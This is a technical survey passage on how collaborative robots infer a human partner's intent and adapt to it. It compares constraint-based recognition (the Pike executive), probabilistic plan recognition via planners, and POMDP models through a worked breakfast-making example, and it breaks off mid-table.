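# How robots infer a human partner's intent and adapt to it: constraint-based, probabilistic and POMDP approaches compared

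## What the robot infers and what it then decides

In human–robot collaboration, a person and a robot each do part of a shared task. In a car factory, for instance, a worker lays out metal parts and a robot welds them. The robot can wait for the worker to order a weld, or it can wait until the parts are in place and then weld them. It can also try to work out which stage of the assembly the worker has in mind and where the next part will go, and get ready. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) open their survey of the field, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, with this example and argue that a robot that could reason about the worker this way would be a far better partner.

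The robot has to infer its partner's intent because no sensor measures it directly. A camera records a hand closing on a part, but not the reason for it. Researchers call this inference intent recognition. Adaptation is the robot's choice of its own actions based on what it has inferred. It may help, keep out of the way, wait for more evidence or ask.

### Activity, goal, plan and intent

An activity is what the person is doing at the moment, such as reaching into a cupboard. A goal is the end state the person wants, such as a hot drink on the table. A plan is a fully or partially ordered set of actions that reaches the goal, and most goals have several plans. Freedman and Zilberstein (2019), in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition*, sort the research by the question an observer has to answer: what the person is doing right now (activity recognition), what they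 are doing overall (plan recognition), or why they are doing it (intent recognition).

These boundaries shift with the level of description. Van-Horenbeke and Peer (2021), in *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, give the example of a trip to the bakery. Going to the bakery is an action for someone who wants bread, but the goal of someone opening the front door. Getting bread is itself a step towards lunch. The same output can therefore count as a recognised action in one system and a recognised goal in another.

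According to Van-Horenbeke and Peer, several authors advise against using the word "intent" at all, because its meaning varies even within a single field. Hoffman and colleagues call the notion "complicated and ill defined" and found that researchers apply it to strategies, choices of object and preferences. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) introduced Pike, a program that runs a plan shared by a human and a robot. It defines an intent as the set of choices in that plan which the human makes and the robot cannot control. The robot's adaptation consists of the choices it does control. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) allows an intent to be any constraint on the plan's open decisions, though usually it just settles one of them, such as which drink to make.

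*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025), a review of robots that push, carry and walk with people, starts at the physical level, with the path or force a person wants to produce, and works up through goals and leader-or-follower roles to plans and preferences. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) use a model trained on images and language to infer intentions from video. They define a goal as the outcome someone wants and an intention as the commitment to act towards it, but treat the two as interchangeable because they assume the person is neither deceiving anyone nor attempting the impossible.

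For most of this work, intent can be defined as the choices a person has made, or will make, about what to do in the shared task. A choice can range from the next reach of a hand to a whole plan.

Because the vocabulary is loose, accuracy figures from different systems rarely measure the same thing. Rahimi and colleagues report up to 80% accuracy on questions about people's intentions in video clips. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Hamrick and colleagues, 2016), a robot correctly inferred where its partner was heading about 73% of the time. We can't tell from these figures which system understands people better. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed benchmark for inferring intent, so researchers mostly measure whether the task went well as a proxy.

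They also think the field has become less ambitious. In the 1990s, researchers built belief-desire-intention models. These drew on philosophical work about intention and could represent false beliefs, distant aims and intentions that depended on circumstances. In most recent systems, the robot picks one item from a short list of goals, places or strategies. This makes the problem tractable but leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by intention.

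### A correct answer that comes too late

Unlike an analyst studying a recording, a robot partner must recognize a person's plan while there is still something left to help with. *Integration of Planning with Plan Recognition Using Classical Planners* (Freedman and Fukunaga, 2015) describes why this is difficult for one well-known method, in which a computer plans how the person would reach each possible goal and compares those plans with what the person has done. The method favours goals that take few steps, so it mistakes the start of a long job for a short one and becomes dependable only after it has observed some of the final actions. *Integration of Planning with Recognition for Responsive Interaction Using Classical Planners* (Freedman and Zilberstein, 2017) argues that plan and goal recognition techniques in general need to observe so many actions that the robot may have no time left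 to compute a response.

Better algorithms can solve only part of this problem, because in some tasks a person's first actions don't reveal their goal. Researchers measure this with "worst-case distinctiveness", the largest number of actions a person can take, while acting optimally, that still fit two different goals. For example, in a game where players stack lettered blocks to form a word that reads from top to bottom, "mother" and "father" start with the same four blocks, so an observer can't tell from those moves which of the two words the player is building.

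Freedman, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *Responsive Planning and Recognition for Closed-Loop Interaction*, showed a computer assistant playing this game at a conference. They could set how many turns the human player took before the assistant joined in. With no head start, the assistant rated the possible words as almost equally likely and sometimes moved blocks in ways that made no sense to the player. With a long head start, it had better evidence, but players had done so much by then that they found the help less useful. These findings are the researchers' own impressions from an hour in which about fifteen people played or watched, so they are weak evidence for where the best setting lies.

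Liu and colleagues' experiment gives firmer evidence that early guesses can be useful even when they are often wrong. They analysed data from 196 people who played an online game with virtual robots. Each round had five or six tasks scattered over a screen, some that either partner could do alone and some that needed both. A "fixed" robot kept to its opening plan unless that became unworkable. A "reactive" robot re-planned each time the person arrived at a task. A "predictive" robot re-planned while the person was still moving, and for half the participants it had to guess the destination from the movement alone.

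The robot that guessed the person's destination was wrong about 27% of the time, but teams still finished a round 0.47 seconds faster with it than with the reactive robot. The reactive robot in turn beat the fixed robot by 0.52 seconds. For the other half of the participants, the predictive robot received the true destination at once and beat the reactive robot by 0.69 seconds, so the guessing robot kept much of the advantage of perfect knowledge despite its errors. The human and robot went for the same task 8.6% of the time with the guessing robot and 14.6% of the time with the reactive one. Participants also rated the guessing robot almost a point higher than the reactive one on a seven-point scale.

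Two features of the game made the guessing robot look better, though. Participants only clicked on a destination, after which their on-screen figure followed a preset curve, so the robot never had to interpret movements that people controlled themselves. The robot could also recover easily from a wrong guess by turning round as soon as the figure's path contradicted it, whereas a bad weld is harder to undo. How sure a robot should be before it acts depends on how serious a mistake would be, and a recogniser that outputs only the most likely goal doesn't take this into account.

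Yet recognition and adaptation long developed "largely as separate research activities", as Levine and Williams observe. They note that work on recognition tended to stop once the program had named a plan, while few studies of how robots adapt dealt explicitly with inferred intent. According to Rieffer-Champlin's *Team Plan Recognition* (2023), psychologists and computer scientists first took up plan recognition in the 1970s to test theories of how human observers understand other people's actions. An observer need not act, which partly explains the separation. Six of the seven recent methods for recognising a team's plan that Rieffer-Champlin surveyed still work offline, analysing the whole record once the activity is over.

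Separating inference from decision causes trouble when the robot starts to act. Many recognition methods assume that only the person is changing the world. In the block game, Freedman and colleagues fed the assistant's own moves into the recogniser as if they were further evidence, and the assistant's mistakes then distorted its next guesses about the player.

Separating recognition from decision-making also hides how little a robot sometimes needs to know. An assistant unsure whether the word is "mother" or "father" can still help to build "ther", which both words contain. The robot has to recognize intent only precisely enough to decide what to do, so the precision it needs depends on the decision. Some recent work joins recognition and decision-making. *Uncertainty-Resilient Active Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants* (2025), for example, combines perception, planning and action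 with attempts by the robot to find out what the person wants.

### Bayes' rule and three decision models

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. For a goal and an observed action it reads:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) ÷ P(action)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that action if the person had that goal. Dividing by P(action), the overall probability of the action across all the goals, makes the results add up to 1. Suppose a worker is equally likely to want the left or the right end of a bench, and a certain arm movement has probability 0.6 if the worker wants the left end and 0.2 if the worker wants the right. After the movement, the probability of the left end is (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.75. The updated probabilities are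 the robot's new belief and the prior for the next movement. Hoffman and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the priors and likelihoods the researcher chose.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, describes a series of choices in a world that the decision-maker can see in full. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on what came before. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward.

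A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, is used when the decision-maker cannot see the whole state and gets only incomplete or noisy clues about it. The robot keeps a belief about what it cannot see, and its policy specifies an action for each belief. Hoffman and colleagues describe an assembly task where the robot cannot see the order in which the worker means to put the pieces together, so it infers the order from the objects the worker selects.

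In a mixed-observability MDP (MOMDP), the robot can observe the physical world but cannot observe certain facts, typically the person's goal. It needs a belief about only those facts, which makes planning easier. With two possible goals, the belief is a single number, the probability of one of them.

### Alice's drink

A small invented example lets us compare the approaches on the same problem. The setting resembles a kitchen scene in Levine and Williams, but the numbers are not from that paper.

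Alice has decided to make either coffee or juice, but the robot doesn't know which. Based on past mornings, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to coffee and 0.4 to juice. Alice first takes either a mug, which goes with coffee, or a glass, which goes with juice. Her plan takes 4 units of effort with the matching container and 6 with the other. The robot sees which container she takes and can then fetch the coffee grounds or the juice, ask her which drink she wants, or keep watching. Fetching the right item earns 10 points, fetching the wrong one loses 10, and asking loses 3 because it interrupts her.

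| | Alice wants coffee | Alice wants juice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before she acts | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cost of her plan with a mug | 4 | 6 |
| Cost of her plan with a glass | 6 | 4 |
| Robot fetches coffee grounds | +10 | −10 |
| Robot fetches juice | −10 | +10 |
| Robot asks a question | −3 | −3 |

Alice's costs affect what she is likely to do, while the points measure how well the robot has served her. A designer who treats the wrong container as impossible, rather than just awkward, can replace the costs with a rule that mugs are for coffee and glasses are for juice.

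In constraint-based recognition, the robot rules out every plan that Alice's choice has made impossible and takes only actions that fit the remaining plans. In probabilistic recognition, the robot keeps all the plans that are still possible and ranks them by how likely each one is, given what she has done. In inverse planning, the robot works out how a sensible person would make each drink and favours the drink that best explains why she took that container. With a POMDP, the robot chooses the action with the best expected result across everything Alice might want, and it can choose to ask her a question.

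## Ruling out plans that no longer fit: constraint-based recognition

Constraint-based recognition works by ruling out plans and needs no probabilities. The list of plans a person might follow must be complete, because the method can't identify a plan that isn't on it.

Henry Kautz and James Allen turned this idea into a logical theory in the 1980s. In *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, Kautz (1991) illustrates it with four plans a person might have: hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods, while robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank. An observer who sees someone get a gun can't deduce anything from these definitions alone, because they specify what each plan involves, not what getting a gun is for. But if the observer also assumes that the list is complete and that every action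 belongs to some plan on it, the person must be hunting or robbing a bank. If the person then goes to the bank, they could be hunting and also cashing a cheque, but Kautz further assumes that the observations belong to as few separate plans as possible, which leaves only robbery.

Kautz wrote about an observer who has to work out what someone is doing but not how to respond. Levine and Williams (2014), in *Concurrent Plan Recognition and Execution for Human-Robot Teams*, applied elimination to a robot that takes part in the plan. In their program, Pike, the candidate plans include the robot's own actions, so ruling out a plan also narrows what the robot can usefully do.

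### A team plan with choices for both partners

Pike is an executive, meaning that it runs a plan that someone has to supply beforehand. Levine and Williams knew of no planning program that could produce exactly the kind of plan Pike needs, and the plans for their robot demonstrations were made by hand.

The plan is contingent, meaning it has alternative branches. Its timing is also flexible, with a range for how long each action may take. The robot chooses which branch to take at some branching points, and the person chooses at the others, where the robot can only observe. Picking one option at every branching point produces a complete candidate plan, though many candidates would fail if carried out.

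In the breakfast example, Alice takes a mug or a glass, the robot fetches coffee grounds or juice, and Alice then makes coffee or pours juice. Only two of the eight combinations work. Either Alice takes the mug, the robot fetches the grounds and she makes coffee, or she takes the glass, the robot fetches the juice from the fridge and she pours it. Alice will also eat either a bagel with cream cheese or cereal with milk, and the robot fetches the cream cheese or the milk. She is late for work, so everything must be ready within seven minutes.

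Pike works out which combinations can succeed by looking at what each action needs and how long everything takes. It records the needs as causal links. A causal link connects an action that produces some condition to a later action that depends on it. Taking the mug, for example, produces the condition "Alice has a mug", which she needs in order to pour coffee into it. In a plan with choices, the first action may never happen, so Pike labels each link with the choices that would make it happen. The mug link carries the label "Alice takes the mug". Whenever an action takes place, every condition it needs must have at least one active link behind it. For the drinks, this produces two constraints, where the arrow means "requires":

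coffee → Alice took the mug, and the robot fetched the grounds

juice → Alice took the glass, and the robot fetched the juice

Several links may support the same condition. If a later action always re-creates the condition, Pike ignores the earlier link. If the later action is optional, Pike keeps both links, because the optional action may be useful as a repair. For instance, a plan can include picking up a dropped mug, a step the robot takes only if the mug falls.

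Another action can also break a link by undoing the condition before anyone has used it. For example, someone might put the mug in the dishwasher after Alice takes it but before she pours. If the plan's timing guarantees this order, Pike rules out that combination of choices. If the order is not fixed, Pike makes sure the mug goes in the dishwasher either before Alice takes it or after she pours. The 2014 version instead stopped with an error whenever it could not tell in advance whether the harmful action would come before or after the action that needed the condition.

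For the timing, Pike calculates how far apart each pair of events can be under each set of choices. This shows which actions must come first and which combinations would miss a deadline. Making coffee takes three to five minutes, and coffee plus a toasted bagel takes more than seven in total, so Pike adds a constraint:

not (coffee and bagel)

Three breakfasts are left: coffee with cereal, juice with a bagel, and juice with cereal.

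### The same deduction for Alice and for the robot

Suppose Alice takes the mug. A separate program, the activity recogniser, detects this and reports it to Pike, which adds it to the constraints. Juice requires a glass, so Alice must be making coffee. Coffee requires grounds, so the robot must fetch them. Coffee also excludes the bagel, so she will have cereal and the robot will need to bring milk. Pike derives all these conclusions, about both Alice's intent and the robot's actions, from the same constraints by the same method.

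Pike uses the constraints in a similar way to check an action before the robot takes it. To check whether the robot may fetch the juice, Pike adds the assumption that it does. Alice would then have no coffee grounds, so she would have to pour juice, which requires a glass. But she took the mug, which contradicts this, so Pike rejects the action.

| What has happened | Breakfasts still possible | What the robot may fetch |
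|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Coffee and cereal; juice and bagel; juice and cereal | Grounds or juice; cream cheese or milk |
| Alice takes the mug | Coffee and cereal | Grounds; milk |
| Alice takes the glass | Juice and bagel; juice and cereal | Juice; cream cheese or milk |
| Alice takes the glass, then the toaster breaks | Juice and cereal | Juice; milk |

The last row comes from a mishap in the paper's story. While Alice is pouring her juice, her cat knocks the toaster oven off the counter. Pike checks the conditions the plan depends on against sensor data. Toasting a bagel requires a working toaster, so Pike rules out the bagel. Only cereal remains, and the robot brings milk.

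Levine and Williams describe this as the robot inferring Alice's "refined intent", but Alice may not have noticed the toaster yet and may still want a bagel. Pike tracks what she can still do, which matches what she wants only once she learns what the robot has already recorded.

Sometimes a mishap rules out every way to finish the plan. If the mug breaks after Alice has taken it and the plan offers no replacement, she can't have coffee, and it is too late in the plan to switch to juice. Pike reports the failure as soon as the mug breaks, without waiting for her to start pouring, which leaves more time for someone or something else to make a new plan.

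Pike lets the robot take an action if at least one successful plan would remain afterwards. This guarantees that some set of future choices by Alice and the robot would work, but not that the robot can cope with whatever Alice chooses. In the first row of the table, fetching the juice passes the test because two juice breakfasts would remain, yet it would stop Alice from having coffee. Levine and Williams accept this, treating the human and the robot as equal partners who may each narrow the other's options. When several actions pass the test, Pike picks one arbitrarily. Anyone who wants Alice's choice to take priority has to write the plan so that the robot chooses after her.

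### Working out the options in advance

Pike must repeatedly check whether the plan can still be completed successfully. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large plan. Pike therefore does most of the reasoning before the task begins and stores the results in a form it can search quickly.

The stored items are prime implicants. An implicant is a set of choices that satisfies all the constraints however the remaining choices turn out. It is prime if removing any of its choices would break that guarantee. Suppose the only rule is that Alice can't make coffee unless the robot fetches the grounds. "The robot fetches the grounds" satisfies the rule whatever Alice drinks, and "Alice has juice" satisfies it whatever the robot fetches. These two prime implicants cover all three combinations that the rule allows. The space saved can be much greater for bigger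 plans. Tests by Levine and Williams usually produced orders of magnitude fewer prime implicants than complete solutions.

During the task, Pike checks a proposed action by looking for a prime implicant that agrees with it. When Alice makes a choice, Pike removes or narrows the entries that conflict with that choice. If no entries are left, the plan has failed. The robot doesn't have to replan after each of Alice's moves, as long as she stays within the alternatives already in the plan.

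### Demonstrations and simulations

In 2014, Levine and Williams tested the drink half of the breakfast task on a robot arm. The arm offered coffee grounds when the person picked up the mug and juice when the person picked up the glass. The 2018 paper adds a demonstration in which a person and several robots assemble part of an aircraft wing. Two robots lift the frame while a third, a Baxter, helps the person attach a rib with a temporary fastener called a cleco. Baxter fetches a cleco if the person picks up the pliers, gets the pliers if the person picks up a cleco, and waits if the person takes both.

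Levine and Williams report that the robots responded with little noticeable delay, but they did not measure how well the teams worked and left a user study for later. The demonstrations are therefore evidence that Pike can run on real robots, but not that people work better with it.

For their main comparison, Levine and Williams generated 2,000 simulated problems that they called "k-intents". In each round, the person picks one of two or three actions, and the robot must then pick the action that matches. Three rounds offering three, two and three options give the person 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible intents. Some of the problems had thousands of possible intents.

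They compared Pike with a variant of an earlier executive called Kirk. Before the task started, the variant picked one intent that could lead to success and planned the robot's actions around it. When the person did something else, it had to plan again, and the robot had to undo its mistake before continuing, just as a robot holding coffee grounds must put them down before it can pick up the juice. Undoing a mistake took half the minimum duration of the mistaken action.

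Pike never had to replan, and it finished 13.4% faster on average. Most of this advantage came from the time the other program spent undoing mistakes, and the researchers chose how long that recovery took. If recovery took no time, Pike would have been only 2.2% faster.

Levine and Williams prove that the absence of replanning also followed from the design of the problems. The robot always acts after the person, and exactly one robot action matches what the person has just done. Pike only has to wait for the person's action and choose the one that matches. It never has to infer a later choice from an earlier one, as it did when it inferred the cereal from the mug, and it cannot rule out any of the person's options by acting first.

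Levine and Williams present the result as evidence that robots should recognise intent and adapt to it concurrently instead of in separate stages, but the experiment better supports a narrower claim, that a robot should keep its options open when mistakes are slow to undo. The program they tested against guessed the person's intent before the person had acted, with no information about which intents were likelier. A separate recogniser that watched each move and passed its answer to a planner would have avoided the same mistakes in these problems.

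Levine and Williams also tested Pike on larger and messier plans. They generated 500 with random branches, durations and dependencies, and gave Pike up to 30 minutes to compile each one. It ran out of time on 124 (24.8%). Only 94 of the 500 had any successful execution, and Pike compiled 75 of those in time to run them. In 64 of the 75 runs (85.3%), the longest delay while the robot was working was half a second or less. That is short enough for most shared tasks, but the 85.3% leaves out the plans that Pike could not compile. Levine and Williams think random plans are probably harder than plans written for real jobs, which is plausible, but they did not run a comparable test on a large set of real plans.

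A plan with fewer alternatives is easier to compile, but one with too few will fail as soon as something unexpected happens. A plan that allowed every possible sequence of actions would be impossible to compile in practice. Levine and Williams recommend including what people commonly do and what commonly goes wrong, such as a gripper needing several attempts to pick something up, and leaving out very unlikely events. Pike doesn't use probabilities, but whoever writes its plans has to judge roughly how likely events are.

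### What Pike assumes about the person

To infer from the mug that Alice will have cereal, the robot has to assume that she knows coffee and a bagel would take more than seven minutes, and that she cares about being on time. If she thinks the toaster is faster than it is, she may take the mug and still intend to have a bagel, and the robot will bring milk for cereal she doesn't want.

Levine and Williams assume that people are rational and will not knowingly make choices that conflict. In the lecture slides *Concurrent Plan Recognition & Execution for Human-Robot Teams*, Levine (2016) also assumes that people are cooperative. But a rational, cooperative person can still be wrong about the toaster, and Pike works as intended only if Alice and the robot understand the plan in the same way. A later program, Epistemic Pike, drops this assumption by representing Alice's and the robot's beliefs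 separately.

Even a person who knows the plan may depart from it. If Alice takes the mug and pours juice into it, but the plan doesn't include this option, Pike can't adapt and reports a failure. The 2014 paper acknowledges this as a major limitation and suggests connecting Pike to a program that makes new plans.

The plan's author could instead add juice in a mug as an option, but then the robot could no longer infer which drink Alice wants when she takes the mug. In the earlier drink example, juice in a mug takes Alice some extra effort but is still possible, whereas Pike's constraints can only allow or forbid it. If they forbid it, the robot treats coffee as certain and loses 10 points by fetching the grounds whenever Alice wants juice in a mug. If they allow it, both drinks remain possible and Pike may fetch either one. A strict plan therefore lets the robot infer more from each action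 but fails more often when people behave unexpectedly.

Kautz faced a similar problem, noting that people often make planning errors and change their minds halfway through. He suggested adding a plan called "Error" that could account for any single action. An observer would then always have an explanation, but could also dismiss any action as a mistake, and so would need some further reason to prefer the meaningful explanation.

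Pike also treats the activity recogniser's reports as certain. In the 2014 demonstration, if the mug moved and the robot hadn't moved it, the recogniser reported that the person was taking it. Someone who pushed the mug aside to reach the glass could have triggered the same report, and Pike would then have deleted every plan that involved juice. Pike only adds constraints while it runs a plan, so it could not restore those plans when the person picked up the glass. A system that gave each report a probability could recover more easily, because it would have made juice unlikely without ruling it out.

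### Two plans that both fit

If Alice takes the glass, juice with a bagel and juice with cereal both remain possible, and Pike can't rank them. Its output wouldn't change even if she had eaten cereal on 99 of the last 100 mornings, because her past breakfasts don't make either plan impossible today.

Counting the remaining plans would not solve this, because the number depends on how finely the plan's author has divided the options. If the author replaces "cereal" with cornflakes and muesli, two of the three remaining breakfasts now include cereal, but Alice is no more likely to want it than before.

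Kautz's rule of preferring the fewest plans chooses between explanations without probabilities, but it can choose badly. A person who gets a gun and then goes to the bank is probably much more likely to be a hunter who needs cash than a bank robber. The rule favours robbery because it counts as one plan, while hunting and cashing a cheque count as two. Kautz recognised that probabilities could capture how some plans are more common than others. He called his theory "simply too weak" for tasks where an observer needs to know the most likely plan.

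Some tasks don't require the robot to rank plans by likelihood. In the wing assembly, a person holding pliers needs a cleco, and the robot can fetch one without considering how often people choose pliers. A robot can also wait if the person will soon make a choice that shows which plan they are following. But if Alice has only a few minutes left and the robot must get either the cream cheese or the milk before she reaches for her food, it helps to know which she usually has.

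In the 2016 lecture, Levine said that future work would include ranking the possible intents and asking the person clarifying questions. Riker, a later extension of Pike, adds probabilities for the person's choices. Freedman and Zilberstein instead used probabilities from the start, estimating how likely each goal was and then planning the robot's response.

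## Ranking plans by probability

If Alice takes the glass, the robot can use her past breakfasts to choose between fetching cream cheese for a bagel and milk for cereal. Suppose that over the last 100 mornings she had coffee 60 times and juice 40 times, ate cereal 99 times and a bagel once, and was always in as much of a hurry as today. Coffee leaves no time for a bagel, so she must have eaten the bagel on a juice morning. She therefore had cereal on 39 of the 40 juice mornings, and the robot can estimate a 97.5% probability that she will have cereal today.

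Early probabilistic systems still used the plan library. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman's *A Bayesian Model of Plan Recognition* (1993) describes a program for understanding stories. The program retrieved plans that could explain a character's actions, connected them in a network of probabilities and calculated which explanation was most likely. Such a system can rank Kautz's hunter who needs cash as more likely than the bank robber.

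Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman's *A Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on Plan Tree Grammars* (2009) treats the library as a kind of grammar. A goal breaks down into subtasks and then actions, much as a sentence breaks down into phrases and then words. The program finds the breakdowns that fit the actions so far and weights each by how likely a person is to choose its goals, methods and order of actions. It can follow someone who switches back and forth between goals.

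Someone still has to write the plan library, and plans for combined goals are especially difficult. The best plan for two goals may not be the two separate plans put together, since one trip to the fridge can supply both juice and milk.

### A planner instead of a plan library

*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) removes the need for a plan library. Its method takes the starting situation, a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and a description of what each action requires, changes and costs. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, then constructs the plans.

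The planner runs twice for each goal. The first run looks for an optimal plan that includes all the observed actions in order, with any other actions in between. The second looks for an optimal plan that does not include that whole sequence. An ordinary planner can do both because Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the task description that switches on once the observed actions have occurred in order. The goal then also requires the marker to be on at the end of the plan in the first run and off in the second.

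They assume that a plan becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. The likelihood of the observed actions O, if the person has goal G, is then:

P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β × Δ))

Here Δ is the lowest cost of a plan with the observed actions minus the lowest cost of a plan without them, and β sets how strongly the person prefers lower-cost plans. In the lecture slides *Planning and Plan Recognition*, Geffner (2011) explains informally that a goal predicts the actions badly if the person would have to go out of their way to perform them, and well if the person would have to go out of their way to avoid them.

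For Alice, with beta set to 1, the calculation after she takes the mug is:

| | Coffee | Juice |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan with the mug | 4 | 6 |
| Cheapest plan without the mug | 6 | 4 |
| Difference (Δ) | −2 | +2 |
| Likelihood of taking the mug | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Belief before she acts | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Belief after she takes the mug | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule. For coffee it is (0.6 × 0.88) ÷ (0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12), or about 0.92. If Alice takes the glass instead, the belief in juice rises from 0.4 to 0.83. This is lower than the 0.92 for coffee because juice started out less likely.

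These figures depend on beta. With beta close to 0, both likelihoods would be close to 0.5 and the mug would barely change the robot's belief, whereas a beta of 3 would raise its belief in coffee above 0.99. Ramírez and Geffner require only that beta be positive, so whoever sets up the robot has to choose a value or estimate one from how people behave.

Because juice keeps some probability, the robot can recover from a misleading observation. Suppose Alice takes the mug and then the glass, and the second container adds 1 unit of effort whichever drink she wants. For both drinks, the easiest plan with these two actions takes 5 units of effort and the easiest without them takes 4. The likelihoods are equal, so the belief in coffee returns to 0.6. Pike would already have deleted every plan with juice in it.

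Ramírez and Geffner show why ranking goals requires considering the cost of avoiding the observed actions, as well as any cost those actions add. Suppose a walker who can move only up, down or sideways has three possible destinations further up the map, one straight ahead and one off to each side. The walker's first step is up, which lies on a shortest route to all three. Avoiding that step would add two steps to the route straight ahead, but none to the routes to either side, which could begin with a sideways move. With beta at 1 and equal priors, this difference gives the destination straight ahead a probability of 47% and the other two 27% each.

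### People who don't take the best route

An earlier version of the method, from *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009), kept a goal only if the observed actions fitted an optimal plan for it, so one wasted step could eliminate the person's real goal.

The 2010 paper illustrates the improvement with a simulated walker on an 11-by-11 grid. The walker starts in the middle of the bottom row and takes an indirect path to E, one of six targets. The path doesn't match a shortest route to any target, so the 2009 method would have ruled out all six. The newer method ranks A, B and C highest for the first three steps, C and D after the seventh, and E alone after the eleventh. After six steps, a route to A that includes the observed path costs 11.2 and one that avoids it costs 8.1. For C the difference is only 0.8, so C ranks higher.

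The formula is an approximation because it uses only the best plan of each kind, without accounting for how many plans there are. Suppose a goal has four optimal plans and only one includes the observed action. If the person is equally likely to follow any of them, the action has a probability of 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5. Freedman and Fukunaga suggest multiplying each side by its number of optimal plans, which would correct this case. Counting those plans takes extra computation, but they show how to do much of it before the task starts.

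The method also assumes that actions have predictable effects and that both the person and the observer know the whole starting situation. Someone looking for a spoon may open one drawer, then another, then the first again. The method would treat most of this as wasted effort because it assumes the person knows where the spoon is. Geffner uses a similar example in his slides to argue for a version in which the modelled person is also uncertain and has to search.

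### What the tests measured

Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of simulated problem, including spelling words with blocks, delivering packages and preparing meals in a kitchen. They generated a plan for a hidden goal, gave the recogniser between 10% and 100% of the plan's actions, and checked whether the hidden goal was among those ranked most likely. With a planner that always finds an optimal plan, the hidden goal was always among them when the recogniser had at least half the actions.

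With fewer actions, a correct answer could be quite uninformative. In the block game, which had 20 possible words, the recogniser always ranked the right word first when given 10% of the actions, but on average six words tied for first. With half the actions, about two words tied.

These results probably make early recognition look easier than it is for a robot partner. The researchers sampled the observed actions from the plan, so a sample of 30% could include some of the last steps, whereas a robot 30% of the way through a task has seen only the beginning. Freedman reports in *Integrating Planning and Recognition to Close the Interaction Loop* (2016) that when he tracked the probabilities over time, the method became accurate only towards the end of the plan.

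The tests also measured only the ranking. They did not check whether goals given a probability of 0.9 were correct nine times out of ten, which matters if a robot uses that probability to decide whether to take a risk. And because a computer generated all the plans, the results can't show how well the cost formula describes people.

The method was also slow. Twenty possible words require 40 planning runs, and with the optimal planner each block problem took 20 to 35 minutes on the hardware of the time. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found needed about 53 seconds, but it often got the costs wrong. Given 10% of the actions, it never ranked the right word first, and given half of them, it ranked the right word first 54% of the time. On the kitchen problems, which had only three goals, the fast planner usually took about a second and ranked the right goal first in at least 88%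 of cases.

An interactive robot has to repeat the planning as the person acts, because each new action changes what the plans must include or avoid. Ten observed actions and 20 goals could require 400 planning runs. Vered and Kaminka (2017), in *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains*, call the formulation "inherently inefficient" for recognition during a task. They add that it can't use motion planners, which compute paths through continuous space, and propose a formulation that can.

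Two changes can make the original method faster. Freedman and Fukunaga point out that the optimal plans don't change as long as the person's actions still fit one of them, so the robot can reuse plans it computed earlier, though this saves less time once the person departs from them. Freedman suggests searching for all the goals at once instead of starting afresh for each, which saves the most time when there are many goals.

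### Where the priors come from

Ramírez and Geffner gave every goal the same prior in their tests. This is reasonable for computer-generated problems, but a real person's habits can outweigh a single action. If Alice made coffee on only one morning in ten, her taking the mug would raise the probability of coffee from 10% to 45%, so juice would still be the better guess.

Equal priors also bring back the problem of counting plans. Suppose the robot knows nothing about Alice's habits and gives coffee and juice 50% each. Taking the mug raises coffee to 88%. If the designer then splits "juice" into "orange juice" and "apple juice" and makes the priors equal again, coffee starts at 33% and taking the mug raises it to only 79%, even though Alice's behavior is the same. Records of what she usually drinks would solve this, but a robot meeting someone for the first time has none.

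To offset what they see as the method's bias towards short tasks, Freedman and Fukunaga propose changing the priors as the task proceeds. At time t, their prior for a goal is:

P_t(G) = P(G) × e^(γ × f(G, t)) ÷ Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, γ (gamma) sets the strength of the adjustment, and f is larger for longer tasks but shrinks as time passes. For example, f can be the cost of the task minus the time elapsed, with a minimum of zero. If two tasks of 4 and 10 steps have equal ordinary priors and gamma is 0.2, the longer task's adjusted prior starts at 77% and falls to 65% at step 7 and 50% at step 10.

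It is not clear how much correction is needed. Ramírez and Geffner's formula uses the difference in length between two plans for the same goal, so a two-step detour counts equally in a short task and a long one. A bias towards short tasks would have to arise less directly, and Freedman and Fukunaga's paper has no experiment that measures it. Recognition also comes late for the simpler reason that people's first actions often suit several goals, and the robot can't determine which of those goals the person has by changing the priors.

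### From a ranking to a response

Freedman and Zilberstein used the probabilities to choose what the robot should do. Their 2017 method finds conditions that the likely goals share and makes those the robot's goal, so the robot can act before one goal clearly becomes the most likely.

Freedman and Fukunaga had already defined the "necessity" of a condition as the total probability of the goals that require it. The robot adopts every condition whose necessity reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose that in the block game "mother" has a probability of 0.5, "father" has 0.3, and the remaining 0.2 belongs to words that share no part of either. The necessities are then:

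| Condition | Necessity |
|---|---|
| The blocks spell "ther" | 0.8 |
| "mo" stands on top of "ther" | 0.5 |
| "fa" stands on top of "ther" | 0.3 |

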